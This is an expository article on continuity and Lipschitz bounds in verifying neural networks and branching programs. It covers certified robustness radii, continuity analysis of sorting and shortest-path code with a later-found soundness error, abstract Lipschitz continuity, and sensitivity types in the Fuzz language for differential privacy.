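# Continuity and Lipschitz bounds in verifying neural networks and programs

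## Continuity, Lipschitz constants and why a branch can break them

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program behaves as required on every input it may receive. Most programs have far too many inputs to test individually, so a verifier (the person or tool that builds the proof) needs a way to extend a fact about one input to nearby inputs, and continuity provides one. Roughly, a function is continuous if small enough changes to its input produce only small changes to its output. Conventional programs are often not continuous, because a conditional branch ("if this holds, do A, otherwise do B") can send two nearly identical inputs down different paths. A standard feedforward neural network with fixed weights is continuous in a stronger sense, because its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. That multiple is the network's Lipschitz constant.

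Three one-line functions of a number x show the main differences. The first, the step function, returns 1 if x is greater than 0 and 0 otherwise. It returns 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 0.000001. However close a positive input is to zero, the output is still 1, so the function has a jump at zero. Tests at a thousand negative inputs would not reveal its value just above zero.

ReLU (rectified linear unit) returns max(0, x). Its graph has a kink at zero but no jump, and two inputs that differ by 0.1 give outputs that differ by at most 0.1. The function x² is also continuous, but it gets steeper without limit. A small change in x changes the output by about twice as much near x = 1 and about 2,000 times as much near x = 1,000.

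The textbook definition of continuity runs as follows. A function f is continuous at x if, for every tolerance ε > 0, there is some distance δ > 0 such that every input within δ of x gives an output within ε of f(x). This guarantees that a suitable δ exists without giving its size, which is awkward for anyone who needs a number. The Lipschitz condition fills the gap. A function is Lipschitz if there is a number L such that, for all inputs x and y,

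‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖.

A verifier that knows L can take δ = ε/L at every input. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, follow the usual convention of calling only the smallest L that works the "Lipschitz constant"; any larger number is a valid upper bound. ReLU has constant 1. The step function has none, and neither does x² over the whole number line. The name comes from Rudolf Lipschitz, a nineteenth-century professor at Bonn. He used the condition to guarantee that a differential equation has only one solution, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026).

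The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of a change when inputs have many coordinates. The Euclidean norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The maximum norm is the largest change in any one coordinate. If every pixel of a 784-pixel image changes by 0.01, the change has size 0.01 in the maximum norm and 0.28 in the Euclidean norm. A Lipschitz constant therefore means little unless we know which norms it refers to.

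A proof often concerns only some of the inputs. In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, Jordan and Dimakis (2020) define the local Lipschitz constant by the same inequality, but restrict x and y to a stated region. The function x² has no global Lipschitz constant, but it has a local one on any bounded interval. Because x² − y² = (x + y)(x − y), its local constant is 2 between −1 and 1, and 20 between −10 and 10.

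### Parnas's claim about software

In June 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan to defend against nuclear missiles, and submitted eight essays on why its software could not be trusted. One of them, on why software is unreliable, compares programs with the products of older engineering (Parnas, 1985, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*). Continuous functions describe an analog circuit well when it stays within its operating range. Such a system "can contain no hidden surprises", he wrote, because small changes in inputs cause correspondingly small changes in outputs. Engineers can make it reliable by analysing the mathematics and testing that the components stay within their range.

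Parnas argued that the functions describing software are not continuous, so the mathematics engineers traditionally use does not help to verify it. Exhaustive testing had worked for early digital machines because they had few states, and it still worked for computer hardware because hardware repeats the same small circuits many times. Programs have too many states and too little repetition for exhaustive testing. Parnas considered this difference between software and hardware fundamental and did not expect better technology to remove it.

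That left logic, which can deal with functions that are not continuous. At a branch, a logical proof splits into two cases. One case covers the path taken when the guard (the condition being tested) is true, and the other covers the path taken when it is false. The proof can work even if the two paths never give the same result. However, the number of cases grows quickly, since thirty independent branches in a row allow more than a billion paths. Many researchers in 1985 hoped that logic would do for software what continuous mathematics does for mechanical and electrical engineering. Parnas thought that this had not yet happened in practice, because the logical expressions that described a program were often harder to understand than the program.

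His argument rests on the number of discrete states and barely mentions branches. Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2012), in *Continuity and Robustness of Programs*, take his claim as the accepted reason why logic became the mathematics of programs, and they name the conditional branch as perhaps the most basic source of discontinuity. But they think the accepted view needs qualifying. Their simplest example is the absolute value, which a program computes by returning x when x is positive and −x otherwise. This function is continuous despite the branch, because the two formulas agree at zero, the only place where a tiny change of input can flip the guard. Sorting a list takes many branches and is still Lipschitz.

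Parnas also expected too much of continuity, which does not guarantee that small changes in input cause "correspondingly small" changes in output. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that a program computing the exponential eˣ is continuous even though it hugely amplifies errors in its input. Replacing the step function with a ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 over a distance of one millionth also makes it continuous, but an engineer would see no practical difference. The guarantee Parnas wanted requires a function with a modest Lipschitz constant.

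### Why a ReLU network is Lipschitz

A feedforward network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer applies an affine map x ↦ Mx + b, where M is a matrix of weights and b is a fixed vector called the bias, and then applies an activation function such as ReLU to every coordinate. The last layer usually omits the activation.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) gives a short proof that such a function is Lipschitz. The first step deals with the affine map. Subtracting two outputs cancels the bias and leaves M(x − y). The spectral norm ‖M‖, which equals the largest singular value of M, is the largest factor by which M can stretch any vector in Euclidean length. The two outputs are therefore at most ‖M‖ times as far apart as the inputs.

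ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. If both are positive, their difference stays the same. If both are negative, they both become zero. If they have opposite signs, the negative one moves up to zero, which brings them closer. When ReLU is applied to two vectors, no coordinate of their difference grows, so the length of the difference doesn't grow either. Tobler and colleagues code ReLU as a conditional branch, "if x > 0 then x else 0". A ReLU network contains thousands or millions of these branches, but none of them breaks continuity or the Lipschitz bound because, as with the absolute value, both sides of the branch give the same value at x = 0.

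The last step is the composition rule. If f has constant L₁ and g has constant L₂, then

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(y))‖ ≤ L₂ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L₂ L₁ ‖x − y‖.

Lipschitz bounds multiply when functions are composed, so a network with weight matrices M₁ to M_K and ReLU between them has a Lipschitz constant of at most ‖M₁‖ × ‖M₂‖ × … × ‖M_K‖, called the product bound. Scaman and Virmaux credit the first such bound for neural networks to Szegedy and colleagues, whose work also drew attention to adversarial examples, tiny changes to an image that make a network misclassify it.

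Any finite weights give a Lipschitz function, whether or not training has made the network accurate. The argument also extends beyond plain ReLU layers. Convolutions are linear maps, so they have spectral norms too. For other activation functions, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives constants of 1 for tanh, 1/4 for the sigmoid and about 1.13 for GELU. When a network adds the outputs of two parts, their constants add, so a residual block, which computes x + φ(x), has a constant of at most 1 plus that of φ. Brau and colleagues make an exception for attention layers, the core of transformers.

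The product is only an upper bound, and in deep networks it can be far above the true constant. The Jacobian of a function at a point is the matrix of slopes of each output with respect to each input. If a function is Lipschitz on the whole input space, its Lipschitz constant equals the largest spectral norm of its Jacobian over all inputs (strictly, the supremum, since the norm may approach this value without reaching it).

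The product of the layers' spectral norms can exceed a network's true Lipschitz constant. For example, let f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(3x₁) + ReLU(x₂). The first weight matrix is diagonal with entries 3 and 1, so its spectral norm is 3. The second is the row (1, 1), with spectral norm √2. Their product is about 4.24. Away from the kinks, the Jacobian of f is one of four rows: (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 1) or (3, 1). The longest has length √10, so the true constant is about 3.16. The product is larger because the first matrix stretches vectors most along the first axis, while the second stretches them most along the direction (1, 1).

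The Jacobian does not exist at a kink. By Rademacher's theorem, a Lipschitz function has a Jacobian almost everywhere, and Jordan and Dimakis handle the remaining points with a generalized Jacobian, which is the set of all limits of nearby Jacobians and their weighted averages. Software can compute the wrong slope at these points. For example, Jordan and Dimakis write the identity function as 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), whose slope is 1 everywhere. PyTorch takes the slope of ReLU at zero to be 0, so it computes a slope of 2 there. Jordan and Dimakis prove that almost every choice of weights avoids this error.

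### From a margin to a certified radius

A classifier computes one score for each class and answers with the class whose score is highest. The scores are continuous, but the answer cannot be, because the label has to switch somewhere between an image labelled "cat" and one labelled "dog". Brau and colleagues stress that no classifier with more than one possible answer is Lipschitz in the strict sense, so the condition applies to its scores. The jump occurs at the last step, when the classifier picks the highest score, and a verifier can use the Lipschitz constant of the scores to compute a minimum distance from an input to the nearest jump.

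Let F be the vector of scores, with Lipschitz constant L in Euclidean norms. At input x, let y be the winning class and m the margin, the gap between the highest score and the second highest. Change the input by δ. The score vector then moves by some vector d with ‖d‖ ≤ L‖δ‖. The lead of y over a rival class j changes by d_y − d_j. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the difference between two coordinates of a vector is at most √2 times the vector's length; the worst case raises one score and lowers the other by equal amounts. The lead was at least m to begin with, so afterwards it is at least

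m − √2 L ‖δ‖.

This is positive whenever ‖δ‖ < m/(√2 L), and the bound holds for every rival, so y still has the highest score. The quantity m/(√2 L) is a certified radius, meaning that no input change with a smaller Euclidean norm can alter the answer. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) gave an early statement of the result. With m = 0.5, the radius is about 0.354 when L = 1 and about 0.000354 when L = 1,000. Measuring both inputs and scores in the maximum norm changes the factor √2 to 2.

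Once someone has computed L, a single run of the network is enough to certify infinitely many inputs. The certificate guarantees that the network gives the same answer for all of them, though that answer may be wrong. It also depends on L being a true upper bound. Tobler and colleagues found a bug that made an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues compute too small an L. They took a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which leaves the network's real sensitivity essentially unchanged. The certifier then computed a constant that was far too small. It certified 98.42% of 10,000 test images as both correctly classified and robust against changes of size 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found changes within that size that altered the answer for 8,682 of the images it had certified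 as robust. Their own certifier comes with a machine-checked proof of its code.

Even a correct L holds only for a network that computes with exact real numbers. Computers round, and Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, observes that the rounded network is not a Lipschitz function, because rounding can make its outputs differ by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. For three ordinarily trained image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the radii people use, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search over images with standard 8-bit pixels found none. An adversary who controls the weights can cause false certificates even at radius 0.3. When Murray gave the MNIST model huge biases that cancel in exact arithmetic, the search refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates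 at that radius. The remedy is to keep the real-number constant and subtract a separate bound on the rounding error from the margin, which is a small correction for ordinary models.

The size of L usually matters much more. Tsuzuku and colleagues order the relevant distances from smallest to largest. Dividing the margin by a computed upper bound gives a smaller radius than dividing by the true global constant. The local constant would give a larger radius, and the distance to the nearest input that changes the answer may be larger still. A certified radius can therefore be valid but too small to be useful. Some programs with branches have good Lipschitz constants, while some neural networks have none. The question is then when continuity helps a proof and when it is missing or too weak to use.

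## Shortest paths and sorting: proving a branching program continuous

Between 2010 and 2012, Swarat Chaudhuri, Sumit Gulwani and Roberto Lublinerman, joined for one paper by Sara Navidpour, built a tool that analyzes a branching program's code and tries to prove the program continuous and then Lipschitz. Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman presented the first version in *Continuity Analysis of Programs* (2010). They had in mind programs whose inputs may be slightly wrong, such as embedded controllers that read unreliable sensors.

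A mathematician could instead start by proving that a shortest-path program does compute shortest paths. Suppose the graph has N edges and every edge weight changes by at most ε. The old shortest path uses each edge at most once, so its length increases by at most Nε, and the new shortest path can't be longer than the old path with its new weights. The same argument works in reverse, so the shortest distance is N-Lipschitz in the weights, meaning that its Lipschitz constant is at most N. Chaudhuri, Gulwani and colleagues rejected this approach in *Proving Programs Robust* (2011) because each such proof fits only one algorithm and they considered it impossible to automate. Their tool analyzes the code one construct at a time, without having to establish what the program computes.

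The programs handle real numbers of unlimited precision and arrays of them. A graph, for instance, is an array of edge weights. The tool measures changes to an array in the maximum norm.

### Branches that agree where the guard flips

The rule for branches resembles the way a student checks a function defined in pieces. The program "if b then P₁ else P₂" is continuous if P₁ and P₂ are both continuous and give the same result at every input where an arbitrarily small change can flip the guard b. Chaudhuri and colleagues illustrate it with this program:

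if x > 2 then x := x/2 else x := −5x + 11

Both formulas are continuous, and the guard can change value only at x = 2. There the first formula gives 1 and the second gives −10 + 11 = 1, so the program is continuous. With 12 in place of 11, the second formula would give 2, and the output would jump from 2 to 1 as x passed 2.

To find the flipping points, the tool roughly turns the guard's inequality into an equation. It then passes a question such as "if x = 2, does x/2 equal −5x + 11?" to Z3, an SMT solver (a program that checks whether logical formulas about numbers and other data can be true). Although continuity is a claim about pairs of nearby inputs, the question contains no ε or δ. The solver only has to compare two pieces of code on the same input, which verification tools could already do.

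The same check works on bubble sort and the Bellman–Ford algorithm. Bubble sort repeatedly compares two neighbouring entries of an array and swaps them if the left one is larger. This guard can flip only when the two entries are equal, and swapping equal entries changes nothing. The Bellman–Ford algorithm keeps a table d of the shortest distances found so far. If going to node w through node v is shorter than the recorded distance, it replaces d[w] with d[v] plus the weight of the edge from v to w. This guard can flip only when the old and new values are equal, so the replacement again changes nothing. Both conditional steps compute minimums or maximums, as ReLU does.

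### Loops that stop at different times

Repeating a continuous loop body a fixed number of times gives a continuous function, but a small change in the input can change the number of repetitions. *A non-local method for robustness analysis of floating point programs* (Gazeau, Miller and Palamidessi, 2012) gives an example that inverts an increasing function g by trial. It starts with y = 0 and adds a fixed step e to y as long as g(y) is less than the input i. If g(y) = y and e = 0.1, the loop returns 0.3 for i = 0.3, but for i = 0.3001 it makes one more pass and returns 0.4. The loop therefore computes a step function, even though its body, y := y + 0.1, is continuous.

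Chaudhuri and his co-authors exclude such cases with a condition they call synchronized termination. Wherever a small change can flip the loop's guard, one more pass through the body must leave the relevant variables unchanged. The staircase violates this condition because an extra pass adds 0.1. Bubble sort satisfies it because its loops use integer counters, which a small change to the array does not affect. The rule also requires that the variables in the proof not depend on variables outside it, because those might change discontinuously.

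Dijkstra's algorithm takes more work to prove continuous than Bellman–Ford. Both keep a table of distances, but on each pass Dijkstra's algorithm removes the node closest to the source from the list of unprocessed nodes and updates the distances of its neighbours. When two nodes tie, a tiny change in one weight can change which is processed first.

Suppose a source has edges of weight 2 to nodes A and B, which have edges to a target T of weight 5 and 6 respectively. After processing the source, the algorithm may pick A, which sets the distance of T to 7. If the weight of the edge from the source to A increases to 2.001, the algorithm must pick B, which sets the distance of T to 8. An increase of 0.001 in one weight can therefore change the distance of T after this pass by 1. But after the next pass, the distance is 7 in the first run and 7.001 in the second.

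A single pass of the loop in Dijkstra's algorithm is not continuous, so the loop rule fails on the algorithm. The 2010 paper introduces a remedy, epoch induction, which groups all successive passes that tie on distance and treats each group as one step. A small enough change can reorder passes within a group, but it can't move a pass from one group to another. The order within a group doesn't affect the state once the whole group has run, so each group is continuous, and the proof proceeds by induction over groups. Chaudhuri and colleagues call the ends of these groups "synchronization points" between the original run and the changed one. The programmer sometimes has to mark the groups by hand.

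Gazeau and colleagues analyze the same algorithm by recording the choices the program makes on one input and replaying them on the other, rather than going pass by pass. With the choices fixed, the two runs cannot branch differently, so standard methods can bound the difference between their results. Further conditions bound the error from replaying choices made for a different input. Gazeau and colleagues also applied the method to CORDIC, an algorithm that many pocket calculators use. It computes a cosine through ever smaller rotations, choosing a direction for each. They had to prove the hardest condition for CORDIC by hand and do not claim that automating that proof would be easy.

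Their conclusion is also weaker than a Lipschitz bound. It allows the outputs to differ by up to k times the change in the input plus a fixed amount ε, which covers both the staircase and rounding. On a computer that stores only multiples of 2⁻³² and rounds down, dividing by 16 has a Lipschitz constant of 1 instead of 1/16, because two neighbouring inputs can round to two neighbouring outputs. With the added ε, k can stay at 1/16. Chaudhuri and his co-authors assume exact real numbers, so their proofs don't account for rounding.

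### From continuity to a constant

A control-flow path is the sequence of assignments that a program executes on some input. The main theorem of the 2011 paper is that a program is K-Lipschitz if and only if it is continuous and every path is K-Lipschitz on the inputs that follow it.

The theorem is easiest to see when the straight line between two inputs x and y crosses from one path's inputs to another's finitely many times. Between crossings, the output changes by at most K times the length of that piece of the line. The output doesn't jump at the crossings, because the program is continuous. The total change is therefore at most K times the distance from x to y. In the example with the guard x > 2, one path has slope 1/2 and the other has slope −5, so the program is 5-Lipschitz.

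Both conditions are necessary. The step function is constant on each of its two paths but is not continuous. The program "if x > 0 then x² else x" is continuous, but its x² path has no Lipschitz constant. The argument also needs the whole line between the two inputs to lie inside the set of inputs under study. The theorem as printed wrongly allows any set. For example, if we restrict the step function to inputs of at most −0.1 or at least 0.1, it is continuous on that set and constant on each path, yet its output changes by 1 between −0.1 and 0.1.

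For the second condition, the tool computes what Chaudhuri and colleagues call a Lipschitz matrix, which is a Jacobian with upper bounds in place of exact slopes. It has a row and a column for every variable, and each entry bounds how fast the final value of one variable can change with the initial value of another. An assignment such as z := −2x + y gives the entries 2 for x and 1 for y. For two pieces of code in a row, the tool multiplies their matrices, by the chain rule. For a branch, it can take the larger of the two entries in each position. For a loop with at most M passes, it raises the matrix of the loop's body to the M-th power, provided that every entry is either 0 or at least 1. Otherwise the powers could shrink, and the slope for a run that stopped early might exceed the bound.

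An example from the 2011 paper shows why the matrix alone proves nothing about the whole program. The example copies inputs a and b to x and y, then computes z := −2x + y if x ≤ y and z := 3y + x otherwise. The matrix bounds the slope of z by 2 in a and by 3 in b. These bounds hold on each path, but the output jumps at a = b = 1 because the two formulas give different values there. The program returns −1 at a = b = 1 and 4.001 at a = 1.001 and b = 1.

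The tool could not simply reuse an existing numerical analysis for this purpose. Chaudhuri and colleagues tried the polyhedra method, which describes the possible values of variables by linear inequalities, on a program that sets z to x + y if that is positive and to −x − y otherwise. The method can establish only that z is at least x + y and at least −x − y. These inequalities put no upper limit on z, so they cannot bound its slope, even though the slope in x is always between −1 and 1.

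For sorting, the second condition is easy to check. Bubble sort, insertion sort and merge sort do arithmetic on positions in the array, but they only copy and move the values in it. Every path therefore leaves each value unchanged and is 1-Lipschitz. Together with the proof of continuity, this gives the whole algorithm a Lipschitz constant of 1, even though a tiny change in the input can move an item to a different position in the sorted array.

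Dijkstra's algorithm adds numbers, and the Lipschitz bound obtained for it depends on how the code is written. In the 2011 version, each pass processes one node and updates several neighbours. Plain matrices then give a slope of at least 2 per pass, and a bound of order 2ᴺ after N passes. The 2011 paper avoids this with a rule for loops that use each entry of the input at most once. If every pass multiplies the running result by a factor of at most 1 and adds at most k times one fresh entry, the loop is kN-Lipschitz. Dijkstra's algorithm satisfies this with k = 1, because it removes each node from its list and never puts it back, so the bound is N. In the 2012 version, each pass handles a single edge, and the matrices give N directly.

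The constant also depends on the norm. If we measure a change to the weights by the sum of the individual changes instead of the largest one, the same rule gives a constant of k, without the factor N. Fuzz, a programming language for private database queries, relies on distances of this kind.

In a ReLU network, the difficulty of the two conditions is reversed. The first always holds because every such network is continuous, so there is no need to look for ties or check when loops stop. The second is hard to check because each pattern of active and inactive units is a path, on which the network computes an affine function, and a network with 100 units can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns. The network's Lipschitz constant is the largest slope over the patterns that occur. Merging matrices at each branch avoids this enumeration by not tracking which path the program took, and the product bound similarly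 ignores which units are active. Both methods can therefore overestimate the Lipschitz constant.

### Results on thirteen algorithms

Chaudhuri and colleagues tested the tool on 13 continuous algorithms. It proved continuity for 11, including bubble sort, merge sort, selection sort, the shortest-path algorithms of Dijkstra, Bellman–Ford and Floyd–Warshall, and the algorithms of Prim and Kruskal for minimum spanning trees (the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects all nodes). It failed to do so for quicksort and one other algorithm. All 13 are either 1-Lipschitz or N-Lipschitz, and the tool found the best constant for 9 of the 11 it proved continuous.

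In the 2011 experiments, the proofs for nine textbook algorithms took between 0.1 and 1.5 seconds each on an ordinary computer of the time, with one to three questions for the solver. The user still had to mark groups of passes and supply some of the harder loop invariants (facts that hold at the start of every pass), and the researchers rewrote several programs by hand to fit the rules.

For Bellman–Ford on a graph with N edges, the tool obtained a bound of N² on the slope, while a short argument about paths gives N. Each update adds one edge weight to an existing distance, which raises the bound by 1. The algorithm goes through all N edges on each of up to N passes, so the matrices count N² additions. No shortest path contains that many edges, but the matrices do not record which additions contribute to the same path.

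The tool's best bound was much worse for Floyd–Warshall, which finds the distances between all pairs of nodes. It was exponential in N³ for N nodes. The algorithm has three nested loops, and its basic step adds two entries of the same distance table. An analysis that treats the table as one variable must assume that the slope can double at each step, because both entries might already depend on the same weights. With 10 nodes there are 1,000 steps, which gives a bound of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. This correctly shows that the program is Lipschitz, but the bound is too large to be useful. A shortest path between 10 nodes has at most 9 edges, so a bound of 9 would be enough.

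A good constant also has uses beyond noisy sensors. Suppose a loop calls a slow function on each entry of a large array. If the loop is K-Lipschitz, a compiler can reuse a stored result for any entry within ε of one already processed, and the final output will be off by at most Kε. In images, where neighbouring pixels are usually similar, this is close to the known technique of skipping every other iteration of a loop. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved the Lipschitz property for some loops in a body-tracking program and a video encoder where other researchers had found that skipping worked. Their rules were not enough to prove it for other loops where skipping also worked.

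### One program, several outputs

Whether a program is continuous depends on which output we look at and which input we change. A shortest-path program can return both the length of the path and the path itself, as a list of nodes. The length is N-Lipschitz, but the path can change abruptly. If one route has length 10 and another has length 10.001, lengthening the first by 0.002 changes the shortest length by only 0.001 but may change the list of nodes entirely. Chaudhuri and colleagues treat two different paths as infinitely far apart, so the path has no Lipschitz constant. Similarly, the total weight of a minimum spanning tree is N-Lipschitz, but the tree itself is not.

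A classifier's scores and its label differ in the same way, and the same remedy applies here. If every weight changes by at most ε, the length of every route changes by at most Nε, so a route that is shorter than all others by more than 2Nε stays the shortest. A verifier can certify the path for graphs with such a margin, but not for graphs where the shortest routes are nearly tied.

In the knapsack problem, the program chooses from N items, each with a cost and a value, to maximize the total value within a budget. This maximum is N-Lipschitz in the item values, by the same argument as for path lengths, but it is discontinuous in the costs and the budget. With a budget of 5 and a single item that costs 5 and is worth 100, the maximum is 100. If the cost rises to 5.001, the maximum falls to 0. Every algorithm that solves the problem exactly has this jump, because the maximum itself is discontinuous.

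The 2011 paper also analyses part of a car's transmission controller, which sets two pressures from the speed and the throttle angle. The analysis took 8.8 seconds and 60 solver queries. The tool proved the first pressure 1-Lipschitz, because it is constant, and reported the second as not Lipschitz. But in the code as printed, the second pressure is constant too, because it is set to 1,000 whenever the gear is at least 3, and both earlier branches choose gear 3 or 4. Either the listing has a mistake or the tool rejected a constant function. Rejecting a constant function would not make the tool unsound, since a sound tool may fail to prove true statements, but it would show that a negative answer does not prove that the function has a jump.

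### An error in the soundness proof

A verification method is sound if everything it proves is true. The 2010 paper reports a proof that its analysis is sound against the ε–δ definition, and the 2012 paper gives a similar theorem. Lee, Rival and Yang (2022) discovered in *Smoothness Analysis for Probabilistic Programs with Application to Optimised Variational Inference* that both claims are wrong. The errors arise with programs that have more than one input.

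A function can be continuous in each input separately and still jump when both change together. Let h(x, y) = xy/(x² + y²), with h(0, 0) = 0. If we fix y at any nonzero number, the denominator is never zero, so h is continuous in x. If we fix y at 0, h is 0 for every x, so it is again continuous in x. By symmetry, h is also continuous in y for every fixed x. But along the line y = x, h equals x²/(2x²) = 1/2 everywhere except at the origin, where it is 0.

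The 2012 rules track continuity in each variable separately and assume that running two continuous pieces of code in a row preserves it. Consider the program

y := x; z := h(x, y)

The first step is continuous in x, and the second is continuous in x and in y separately. By the rules, z should then be continuous in x, but it is 1/2 for every x other than 0, and 0 at x = 0. The 2010 rules track continuity in several variables together, which is the stronger property, but they have a different mistake. They let the user infer continuity in x and y together from continuity in each, and h itself is a counterexample to that inference.

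These counterexamples need division, but Lee and colleagues found a simpler one that affects both versions. Its first step sets y to 0 if x < 0 and to 1 otherwise, and its second sets z := x + y. The first step leaves x unchanged, so x is continuous there, and z is continuous in x in the second step. The rules allow these two facts to be combined to conclude that z is continuous in x for the whole program. This is false because z also depends on x through y, which jumps at x = 0.

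The loop rule fails as well. Lee and colleagues consider a loop that runs while 0 < x < 1. If x is at most 1/2, each pass adds x to y and then doubles x. If x is above 1/2, the pass adds 1 − x to y and sets x to 1, which ends the loop. Starting from x = 1/8 and y = 0, the loop adds 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, so y ends at 7/8. In general, if y starts at 0, any starting x between 0 and 1 gives a final y of 1 − x, which approaches 1 as x shrinks to 0. But at x = 0 the loop does not run, and y stays at 0. The loop still satisfies synchronized termination, because its body is continuous and changes nothing at x = 0 and x = 1, where the guard can flip. The discontinuity arises because the number of passes grows without limit as x approaches 0. Every fixed number of passes gives a continuous function, but the limit of these functions may not be continuous. Loops with a fixed number of passes, such as those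 in bubble sort, do not have this problem.

Lee and colleagues argue that such errors slip in easily and go unnoticed, in this case for twelve years, though they do not think the errors are hard to fix. Their own analysis finds the differentiable parts of programs in statistics and machine learning. They state five assumptions about the property to be proved and show that the analysis is sound for any property that meets them. Composition does not preserve some properties, such as continuity in each variable separately. They then applied the analysis to 13 representative programs in Pyro, a language for statistical models.

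The errors are in the rules for proving continuity, so acceptance by the original rules alone does not prove that a program is continuous. The errors do not affect the theorem that combines continuity with the slopes of the paths. Sorting and shortest distances are still continuous, since direct arguments show that they are Lipschitz. A verifier of ReLU networks does not need rules of this kind.

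### Distances between properties of data

Programs often process data other than real numbers. A program with integer inputs is trivially continuous, because the only arbitrarily small change to an integer is no change, but the Lipschitz condition still restricts how much its output can vary. For example, the program "if x > 0 then x := x + 1" on integers maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 2, and its Lipschitz constant is 2. Chaudhuri and colleagues usually treat integers as real numbers and run the same analysis, but that fails here because the program jumps at 0 on real numbers. They mention a variant for such cases that checks a slightly weaker property than continuity.

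With files and text, it may not even be clear what a small change is. Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity*, propose to measure the distance between properties of the data instead of the data themselves. One map η takes an input to everything that shares a chosen property with it, and another map ρ does the same for outputs. A program f satisfies the condition with constant k if, for all inputs x and y,

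distance(ρ(f(x)), ρ(f(y))) ≤ k · distance(η(x), η(y)).

Inputs with the same property must therefore give outputs at distance 0. If both maps leave the data unchanged, the requirement becomes the ordinary Lipschitz condition.

The main example is a crude malware detector that counts how often the byte "a", standing for a malicious pattern, occurs in a file. The input property is the file's content regardless of byte order, and the distance between two files is the number of single-byte edits needed to make their contents match in this sense. The files "ab" and "ba" are therefore at distance 0, although turning one into the other takes two edits. The output property is the interval of width 10 that contains the count, such as 0–9 or 10–19, and the distance between two intervals is the difference between their upper ends. One edit changes the count by at most 1, so the count moves at most to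 the next interval and the constant is 10. No smaller constant works, because adding a single "a" can take the count from 9 to 10. An attacker who edits a few bytes can therefore change the verdict only by a limited amount. File length would be a bad input property, because files of the same length would be at distance 0 but their counts could fall in different intervals, so no constant would work.

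The same idea can express a program's vulnerability to SQL injection, where an attacker types database code into a field meant for data. Suppose a login page expects a user number such as 3 and looks up one row. If an attacker enters "3 OR 1 = 1", the condition holds for every row and the program returns the whole table. Campion and colleagues suggest comparing inputs by their number of Boolean operators and outputs by their number of rows. These two inputs differ by one operator, but with a million users the outputs differ by 999,999 rows, so the Lipschitz constant is at least 999,999.

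They also give rules for proving the condition from a program's code, which generalize the 2012 system. Ordinary Lipschitz bounds multiply when one function follows another, but that can fail here because the property one step controls may not be the one the next step relies on. The rule for two consecutive steps therefore requires the two properties to be compatible. The rule for loops requires either that the distance behaves continuously as iterations accumulate or that the number of iterations is bounded. The loop that refuted the earlier rules has no such bound.

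## A private database query: types and logics that bound a program's sensitivity

In *Distance Makes the Types Grow Stronger*, Reed and Pierce (2010) introduced Fuzz, a language for private database queries in which a program's type includes a Lipschitz bound. Researchers in type systems and privacy call this bound the program's sensitivity. A type normally specifies a kind of value, such as a number or a list. In Fuzz it also limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input, so type-checking a program proves the bound.

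### Why privacy needs a sensitivity bound

Reed and Pierce start with the query "How many patients at this hospital are over the age of 40?" The exact answer looks harmless because it combines many people's data. But anyone who already knows the age of every patient except John Doe can work out from it whether he is over 40. The usual remedy is to add random noise to the answer, and differential privacy states how much protection the noise must give. A randomized query q is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases b and b′ that differ by one patient's row and any set S of possible answers,

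Pr[q(b) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[q(b′) ∈ S].

A smaller ε gives more privacy. Suppose ε is 0.1 and a patient fears that the published answer will lead an insurer to refuse cover. If the risk of refusal is 5% without the patient's row, adding the row raises it to at most about 5.5%.

The amount of noise depends on the query's sensitivity c, the most that one row can change the exact answer. The standard method draws noise from the Laplace distribution, whose density at x is proportional to e^(−|x|/k), where k sets the spread. Adding or removing a row moves the centre of the noisy answer's distribution by at most c, which changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^(c/k). Setting k = c/ε makes this factor e^ε, as the definition requires. One patient changes the count by at most 1, so for ε = 0.1 the noise has an average size of 10, which hardly matters in a hospital with thousands of patients.

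The query "Is John Doe over 40?", answered with 1 or 0, also has sensitivity 1, and the same noise makes its answer useless. Returning 1,000 instead of 1 doesn't help a snooper, because the sensitivity rises to 1,000 and the noise grows with it.

If a programmer underestimates c, the noise is too small and the privacy guarantee is false. Abuah (2026) points out in *Forte* that the program still runs and its answers look plausible. Testing is therefore a poor way to find the error.

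### Types that carry distances

Every type in Fuzz has its own distance. Two real numbers x and y are |x − y| apart. The distance between two databases is the number of rows that are in one but not the other. The arrow ⊸ marks a function with sensitivity 1, and the ordinary arrow → marks a function with no bound on its sensitivity. To express other sensitivities, Fuzz scales the distance on the input. The type !₂ℝ contains the real numbers with all distances doubled, so 3 and 4 are 2 apart. The function 2x has sensitivity 2 on ordinary real numbers, which is the same as sensitivity 1 on !₂ℝ, so its type is !₂ℝ ⊸ ℝ.

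Pairs come in two types, one whose distance adds the changes in the two components and one whose distance takes the larger change. Adding the two numbers in a pair has sensitivity 1 under the sum distance but 2 under the maximum distance. Copying a number x into the pair (x, x) has sensitivity 2 under the sum distance and 1 under the maximum distance. Programmers choose the type that suits how they will use the pair.

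The copying example also shows why the type checker counts how often a program uses a variable. Reed and Pierce took this idea from linear logic, which treats assumptions as resources that a proof uses up. Each variable in Fuzz has an annotation that limits how strongly the result may depend on it. For example, 2x + 3y requires the annotation 2 for x and 3 for y.

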